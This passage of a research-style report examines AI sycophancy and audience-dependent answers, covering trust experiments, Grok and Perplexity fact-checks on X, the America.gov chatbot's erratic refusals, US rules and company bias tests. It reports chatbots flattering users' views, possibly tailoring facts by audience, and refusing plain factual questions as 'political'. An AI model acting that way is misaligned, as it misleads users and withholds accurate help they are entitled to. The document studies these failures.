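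People may place less trust in an assistant that better resists pressure to agree, even if it is polite. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. A version instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful received an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the default model. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the models toward wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model.

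The trust ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so this does not show that users prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed both tone and agreement. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the others, despite its instructions, which may be why they trusted it less.

### The incentive for developers

Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences give developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. Agreement earns good ratings in training and brings users back. If a 13% higher rating for likely reuse meant that 13% more users returned each month, the agreeable assistant would have kept about twice as many of its original users as its rival after six months (1.13⁶ ≈ 2.1). People may not follow their stated intentions so closely, especially intentions reported after a single conversation.

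A company that acts alone also takes all the losses from being less agreeable. If its assistant helps two neighbors settle an argument about tariffs, both benefit, but the neighbor whose side lost may switch to a competitor.

The incentive seems to weaken at high levels of agreement. Naveed and Fain found no significant gain in trust, respect or satisfaction when they made the model more sycophantic than its default. The most sycophantic version kept the right answer under pressure only 8.7% of the time, so a company that released it would lose much accuracy for no measurable gain in approval. But with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. The results also give companies no reason to make the model less sycophantic than its default, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral.

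### When neutral answers win trust

Other evidence suggests that people value an assistant that doesn't take sides. For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions without knowing which models had written them. Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI.

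The researchers then told the models to be neutral. On the death penalty, one of Google's models now gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states disagree. Participants saw less slant in such answers, rated them as better, and were more likely to trust them and consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the instruction reduced perceived slant especially among Republicans. A version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) calls the increase in Republicans' interest in future use modest.

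These results conflict less with the sycophancy experiments than they seem to. If the default answers leaned left, making them neutral moved them closer to Republicans' views, so Republicans may have been responding to greater agreement rather than to neutrality. Democrats are a better test, because neutral answers would be further from their views than the default answers were. Stray and colleagues' study also helps separate neutrality from agreement, because people on both sides of an issue approved of balanced answers almost as much as of answers that favored their own side. Participants in both studies were also rating answers to other people's questions, whereas in Rathje and colleagues' experiments a chatbot challenged participants' own opinions.

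Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Harrison that people may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. People's trust in a chatbot can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Americans used a chatbot that offered eight news stories about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax.

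In the first experiment, with 177 people, those who believed strongly in conspiracy theories trusted the chatbot more than those who did not. The strong believers read about as many mainstream stories as the others, but spent less time on them than on the alternative ones. In the second experiment, 58 people selected for their beliefs about climate conspiracies showed the same difference in trust. The chatbot was consistent, since it offered everyone the same eight stories, and the group that usually distrusts the media trusted it. But it gave the hoax claims as much space as established science. Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that such balance can "end up legitimising misinformation". Neither experiment included a one-sided chatbot for comparison, so the balance may not have caused the trust.

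### When people can see an inconsistency

People react to inconsistent answers when they see them side by side. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension for checking statistical claims in an article about films. The extension had an automatic checker, an AI chat, a searchable table and a chart builder, all using the same data. A common theme in comments from 12 of the 22 participants was that trust grew when the tools agreed and fell when they did not. One participant got different correlations from the two AI tools and asked, "why are the numbers not consistent?" Another stopped using the automatic checker after its first verdict was wrong.

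Trust sometimes fell even when two different figures supported the same conclusion. An assistant that gave slightly different numbers at random could therefore lose trust for a harmless reason. Agreement could also reassure people too much, because both AI tools ran on GPT-4.1 and could easily share a mistake. On claims that the researchers considered misleading, the automatic checker gave the right verdict only 41% of the time, and participants did so 52% of the time.

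The experiment tested inconsistency between tools used by one person, not between answers given to different audiences. Its participants also came from a university and were unusually comfortable with charts and AI. It does show that some users notice conflicting answers and care about them. But to notice a conflict on a political question, they would first have to find out what the assistant had told someone else.

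### Fact-checking on X

On X, the chatbots Grok and Perplexity answer users in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, a figure Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*. But in a summary circulated in February, Renault and colleagues gave the count as 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the bots.

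Wack and Warren report that Grok 3 agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Because the fact-checkers themselves disagreed on about two posts in five, matching one of them doesn't show that Grok's verdict was right.

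The February summary is less favorable. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The version tested may matter, because Renault and colleagues also found that Grok did better when they used its API. Averages can also hide failures at important moments. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes the bot's difficulties while fake and recycled footage of strikes was spreading.

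Users cannot easily check many of Grok's answers. Wack and Warren analyzed its replies from early 2026 and found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Someone who accepts one of the vaguer replies is mostly trusting Grok.

X users don't share a single source of fact-checks, even though the bots' answers are public. People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A Republican and a Democrat who each asked their party's usual bot would sometimes get opposite verdicts, even if each bot gave the same answer to everyone.

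The name of the bot also affects how people respond to its verdicts. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So an assistant that tells everyone the same thing may still not persuade everyone if one party distrusts the company behind it.

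### Corrections from a chatbot with the other side's politics

If people trusted only assistants that shared their politics, a correction from an assistant with the opposite leaning should have little effect. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this with 705 Americans in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1, one instructed to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. Each searched news outlets on its own side, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, but also had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. Every answer began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

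In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5. They checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again after checking it. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | Assigned chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
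|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference to these changes. The main exception was for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. Trust in these rose less when the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant than when they saw it as closer to the middle. Perceived politics had no detectable effect for false headlines.

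People were more partisan when they could choose a chatbot. About 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The two experiments suggest that people prefer a source on their own side but will still follow a verdict from the other side once they have read it. That is encouraging for a consistent assistant, provided people use it.

People also followed the chatbots' mistakes. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised it. At those rates, a chatbot that judged 51% of true headlines correctly and the rest incorrectly would leave average trust in them unchanged. The actual chatbots called 80% to 91% of true headlines true, so they raised trust in true headlines overall.

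The experiment had no group that rated the headlines twice without a fact-check, so part of the change may have come from being asked again. It also measured trust in the headlines, not in the chatbots. A participant could have called a chatbot biased and still accepted its verdict, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted AI advice less but were just as affected by it.

### The missing experiment

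None of these studies tests how trust changes when people learn that an assistant told someone else something different. The study by He and colleagues came close, because participants knew that the two chatbots used different news outlets, but they checked different headlines with each one and so never saw the chatbots disagree. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may stop preferring sycophantic AI once they can see the sycophancy, as they would lose trust in a friend whose praise turned out to be insincere.

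A suitable experiment would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and have them ask an assistant about tariffs. Everyone would get an answer that leaned toward their own side, taken from a real model. The researchers would then assign participants at random to learn one of five things:

| What the participant learns next | Why the group is needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Gives the starting level of trust |
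| The assistant gave a member of the other party the same answer | Shows whether visible consistency raises trust |
| The assistant gave a member of the other party the opposite answer | Shows the effect of exposed audience dependence |
| The assistant gave a member of the participant's own party the opposite answer | Shows how much of that effect comes from any inconsistency |
| A different assistant gave a member of the other party the opposite answer | Shows how much comes from reading an opposing view |

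The last group matters most. Without it, researchers could mistake doubts raised by good opposing arguments for a loss of trust in the assistant.

Participants would rate the assistant's bias and trustworthiness, then bet a small sum on a factual question after hearing its answer. A week later, they would choose between it and another assistant. The bet and the choice would show whether people act on the trust they report. Judging by the spread of ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of trust as large as the gain from agreement. Detecting a loss half that size would take about 700 per group.

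The echoing assistant from the washing machine example shows how much a user's confidence should change. When a user leans "true" and the assistant answers "true", the user should be 57.5% confident in that answer. That should fall to 50% if the user learns that a neighbor with the opposite leaning was told "false", and rise to 84% if the neighbor was also told "true". Researchers could tell participants the echo rate and check whether their bets move by similar amounts.

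People might instead decide that the assistant was honest with them and flattered the other party. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw agreement as a lack of bias, which makes this plausible. The researchers should also ask participants which of the two answers they think is more accurate. If most people on each side chose the answer their own side received, revealing the inconsistency might do little to reduce their trust. If trust fell sharply only when the same assistant had told the other party the opposite, companies would have a commercial reason to be consistent, at least where users could compare answers.

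## How the public, politicians and companies react when inconsistency is exposed

People who post a screenshot of a bad answer from an AI assistant rarely know which fault they have found, because one screenshot could fit any of three. The assistant may lean one way for everyone, as GPT-5.5 did when it argued only against the death penalty in the Washington Post's test. Its answers may vary by chance, so that someone gets an answer at noon and a refusal an hour later. Or they may vary by audience, so that Democrats and Republicans get different accounts of the tariffs.

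A test for one fault can miss the others, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, an assistant that flattered every user would have no overall lean if its users were evenly divided.

### The America.gov case

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a government chatbot that draws its answers from about 29,000 federal websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the General Services Administration runs it. It uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

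The Associated Press (AP) asked the America.gov chatbot about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. The chatbot replied that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, according to the AP report *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026).

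*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes a similar reversal on grocery prices. On Tuesday morning, the chatbot cited official data showing that prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. That afternoon it refused to answer the question, and by evening it was answering such questions again. Yet when the lawyer Marc Elias asked it about Trump's attacks on elections that same afternoon, it answered. Elias wrote in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* that he found the answers surprisingly truthful.

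By Wednesday morning, colleagues at one news organization were getting different responses from the chatbot. The table combines three reports: *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, Axios, 2026); *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (Raw Story, 2026), which relays posts by the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale; and *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), a story by the news agency AFP.

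| Who asked on September 30 | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Lotz, around 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020; January 6; Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused all three |
| An Axios editor in New Jersey | The same questions | Refused |
| An Axios colleague in northwest Arkansas | Who won the 2020 election | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| Dale | Who won in 2020; whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history | Refused both |
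| AFP | Whether there was widespread fraud in 2020 | Refused |
| AFP | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, citing official price data |
| Lotz, by the afternoon | The same three questions | Answered all three |

When the chatbot refused, it described the questions as requests for "political commentary". When it did answer Lotz about January 6, it said that people had broken into the Capitol. Another Axios colleague, in Florida, found that rephrasing the question of who won in 2020 could change the response on the same morning.

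Democrats promoted the answers that contradicted Trump. Senator Adam Schiff of California posted one and wrote, "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." The answer was accurate, so his praise doesn't show whether he valued its accuracy or its agreement with his own views.

### Why outsiders could not tell chance from design

Several journalists treated the refusals as deliberate. Raw Story's headline used the word "reprogrammed", and Legum wrote that the chatbot "was censored". Fortune published the AP story *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) under a headline that blamed the White House for making the chatbot stop answering. But the AP text published by ABC News reports that the answers changed, but not who changed them, and AFP called the cause unclear.

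The White House told Axios that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate federal information, without confirming or denying a deliberate change. The GSA did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails. The chatbot replied that it could not share its instructions.

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz three innocent explanations. The questions might be so close to the model's limit for political content that it answers only some of the time, by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle the same question differently. Or the site might be reusing stored responses, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be aligning the output with what the president or the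 president's party wants.

Suppose the chatbot refuses a question about the 2020 election half the time, and each response is independent of the others. If 1,000 people ask once on Tuesday and once on Wednesday, about 250 will get an answer followed by a refusal, which will look to them like censorship. Another 250 will get a refusal followed by an answer, and they have much less reason to post about it. If four colleagues each ask once, the chance that they all get an answer or all get a refusal is only one in eight.

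Chance therefore explains the mixed responses at Axios quite well, but it seems to explain runs of refusals less well. If the New Jersey editor asked all three of Lotz's questions, the two of them received six refusals, which would happen one time in 64 if each response were drawn independently. But if the site stored its first response to each question and reused it, the six refusals came from only three draws, which would all be refusals one time in eight. A hundred screenshots taken within two hours could then all show the result of the same draw.

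A deliberate change could explain the refusals that began during Trump's speech. But a complete ban on the subject wouldn't explain the answer in Arkansas, unless that answer had been stored before the ban. Nor would it explain why the site was answering Lotz again by the afternoon, unless someone had lifted the ban. There may also have been both a deliberate change and some chance involved, since a new instruction to avoid political commentary could have raised the refusal rate from 10% to 50%, with chance determining which requests were refused.

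A tester could have distinguished some of these possibilities by asking the chatbot the same set of questions, reworded to avoid stored responses, from several places in every two-hour period. If the refusal rate had jumped from 20% to 80%, about 15 fresh responses before the jump and 15 after it would usually have been enough to detect the change. The test would not have shown who caused the jump or why, because a company could have updated its model without any request from the White House. Only the operator's records could settle that, by showing which instructions were in force, which model answered, and whether the response was stored.

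The America.gov case is poor evidence that the chatbot tailored its answers to its audience. The reporters compared its answers across times, places and wordings, but not across users' politics. The refusals may have been random, or officials may have ordered them, in which case the chatbot favored the president no matter who asked.

The government will soon have more information it could use to tailor answers. From early 2027, people are supposed to be able to use America.gov for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, and they will sign in through the government's Login.gov service. The executive order Trump signed at the launch forbids the site from creating "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans, which may limit how much the chatbot can learn about the person asking.

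### What American rules forbid

American politicians were trying to regulate biased answers before America.gov existed. In July 2025, Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

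The complaint behind Trump's executive order on "woke" AI was political bias. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made images celebrating those of other races. The second model treated the groups named in requests unequally, but it could still have treated everyone who made the same request alike.

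The order does not forbid AI systems from tailoring answers to their audience. Its neutrality rule covers intentional slant, but sycophancy can develop during training without anyone intending it. The exception for judgments prompted by the user might even protect tailoring. A company could argue that a user who mentions voting for Trump has prompted a Republican account of the tariffs.

The truth-seeking principle would catch some cases indirectly. If an assistant tells one citizen that the tariffs cost a typical household $50 and another that they cost $500, at least one answer is false. The principle is much less likely to catch two different selections of true facts, the kind of tailoring the Princeton audit mainly found.

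*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from White House budget director Russell Vought, sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask every company that sells them a language model for a policy on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for further information, including the results of bias tests that use "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Vought adds that comparisons across languages will be necessary in some instances.

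An agency could use this optional tier to require a company to compare its model's answers when a Democrat and a Republican ask the same question, repeating the question enough times to measure chance variation. But the guidance doesn't mention such a test, and a company that supplies only the required documents doesn't have to compare any answers. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

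In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that the enforcement is weak because companies can evaluate themselves and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Grok's 18-month federal contract began in September 2025, so the contract was still in effect when America.gov launched. A coalition that included Hickok's organization had warned that using Grok violated the president's order, but the government kept expanding its use.

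Hickok also criticizes the reporting system because complaints usually go to the company and stay out of public view. This makes inconsistency particularly hard to detect, because a Democrat and a Republican who each reported an answer would have no way to discover that their answers conflicted. A public register of complaints would at least let someone else compare the two.

The order is also hard to apply to America.gov's refusals. A chatbot that declines to say who won the 2020 election has not said anything false. An instruction to avoid all political questions might count as neutral, but an instruction to avoid only the facts that embarrass the president would look like a partisan judgment. The public would need to see the instructions to know which kind the chatbot was given. Vought's guidance lets agencies request them from companies but does not require anyone to publish them.

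Some politicians have criticized chatbots for agreeing with users rather than for leaning to one side. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, criticized them for telling users what they want to hear. Her complaint comes closer to audience dependence, because an assistant that pleases people who disagree must give them different answers. Her criticism did not create a rule, and a rule against flattery would cover only part of the problem. An assistant that gives Greek and Turkish speakers different accounts of the Aegean may simply be repeating what it learned in each language.

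### Responses outside the United States

Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of simulated voters and asked for voting advice. In more than half the cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views. The authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for such advice.

The bias in these chatbots appeared as too little variation in their advice. Voters with different priorities should get different recommendations under the same rule, but often they didn't. A regulator that required identical advice for everyone would have treated this failure as compliance.

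The European Union's AI Act has no general rule that two users must receive the same account of a contested question. It bans certain harmful forms of manipulation and classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. A general-purpose assistant is not normally intended to influence votes, even if people use it to choose a candidate. Hickok mentions that European authorities investigated Grok's owner and that Asian countries removed the chatbot from the market. Those actions mainly concerned sexualized images, not political inconsistency.

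### What companies promise and test

OpenAI's public commitments go further than the American order. OpenAI says in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that the assistant should not change its stance just to agree with the user, and that the facts in its answer to an objective question should stay the same however the user phrases it.

In February 2026, OpenAI applied the document to national versions of ChatGPT. A country's version can have its own language and tone, but localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts", according to *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The word "balance" rules out choosing different true facts for different countries. Personalization cannot override the rule either, so the rule should also cover ChatGPT's memory.

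OpenAI makes this promise for products it offers directly to consumers. It also promises that when a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer will state what kind of information is missing and why. A student who saw such a notice would know to look elsewhere. America.gov's users learned only that the chatbot did not provide political commentary.

OpenAI is piloting a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia, using local curricula and teaching methods. Local content need not conflict with a promise of consistency. An Estonian pupil may need more detail about the Soviet annexation of 1940 than a Brazilian one, but both can still get the same facts. Estonia would be a good place to test this because many of its residents speak Russian. Researchers could ask the standard and localized versions about 1940 in both languages and compare the four sets of answers. OpenAI's statement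 about the pilot includes no such comparison.

The Princeton audit tested the consumer product that the promise covers. The Michigan answer shifted toward the Democrats when memory was on, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed balance of facts, although such failures may be rare. The evidence on language is mixed. GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly consistent on the Swiss votes, but Chupilkin's averages for models from three companies, including one from OpenAI, differed noticeably between Russian and Ukrainian.

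OpenAI's own test of political bias, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), varied the question but not the user's profile. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, wording each topic in versions that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader scored the answers for five faults, such as stating the model's own political opinion, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant. The newest models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones.

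Loaded wording hints at who is asking, so this test compares different users to a limited extent. But the prompts included no memories or stated party membership, and the grader scored each answer separately. Answers given to a Democrat and a Republican could each look acceptable alone and still emphasize different facts.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most questions are not about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the political ones.

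Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair taking opposite political sides. One might ask for an argument that Democratic healthcare policy is better, and the other for an argument that Republican healthcare policy is better. An AI grader judged whether the model engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs.

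This is a poor test of whether the model tells two users the same thing, although it is a good test of whether it treats two sides alike. A model that flattered every user could write equally good essays, a liberal one for the liberal and a conservative one for the conservative, and it would pass the main part of the test. Checking for opposing views makes this harder but doesn't remove the problem. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' stress test, the same Claude model usually shifted toward the views of insistent users.

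In its January 2026 constitution, a document it uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, provide balanced information on contested questions, and avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis. If Claude followed that last instruction perfectly, it could not mislead two people by telling each a different part of the truth. But the constitution only states aims and contains no measurement of what Claude tells different users.

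Testers could fairly easily extend both the OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations by attaching each existing question to several user histories and measuring how much the answers differ between users, after subtracting chance variation. They could then check directly whether OpenAI keeps its promise about personalization, instead of inferring it from answers to users the model knows nothing about.

### Correction, refusal or a rival chatbot

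Companies correct a fault most readily when anyone can see it in a single conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users posted examples of it praising bad ideas. People could see the flattery without comparing answers to different users, and hardly anybody defended it. But sycophancy did not end there. A year later, the default version of GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's experiment still agreed with users' stated views well over half the time.

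A company can also respond to exposure with a "correction" that merely suits its owner. Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization, for example, changed overnight after Musk objected to it. xAI and OpenAI both reacted quickly to public attention, but only OpenAI's change clearly made the answers more trustworthy.

Companies can also avoid embarrassing answers by having their AI decline to answer. During the 2026 midterm campaign, the voting-rights group States United collected AI replies to voters' questions in several states. According to its report, *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began answering some of these questions with only links from about February 2. The change was more pronounced for election questions than for others. The group was still collecting replies at the time, so the finished report cannot have caused the change.

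Google's AI attributed the change to efforts to improve accuracy and make AI search more profitable, but a model's account of its developer's reasons is unreliable. A list of links leaves less room for tailoring than a written answer, but two users could still receive different links, and voters have to do the work they wanted help with.

Complaints that a chatbot leans politically tend to lead to rival chatbots. Gab offers Arya to conservatives who distrust mainstream chatbots, and Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that there is demand for such products, since most participants chose the chatbot on their own political side. A rival may give all its users the same answers, but it makes the two parties less likely to share a source.

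Politicians have less to complain about when an AI assistant tailors its answers to each audience. A party whose voters receive unwelcome answers can accuse the company of bias and demand a new rule, as Republicans did in 2025. If an assistant flatters both parties' voters, each party would have to object to answers that its own supporters like. People who need both sides to accept the same facts, such as teachers, election officials and fact-checkers, are the most likely to object, but they too usually see only their own answers.
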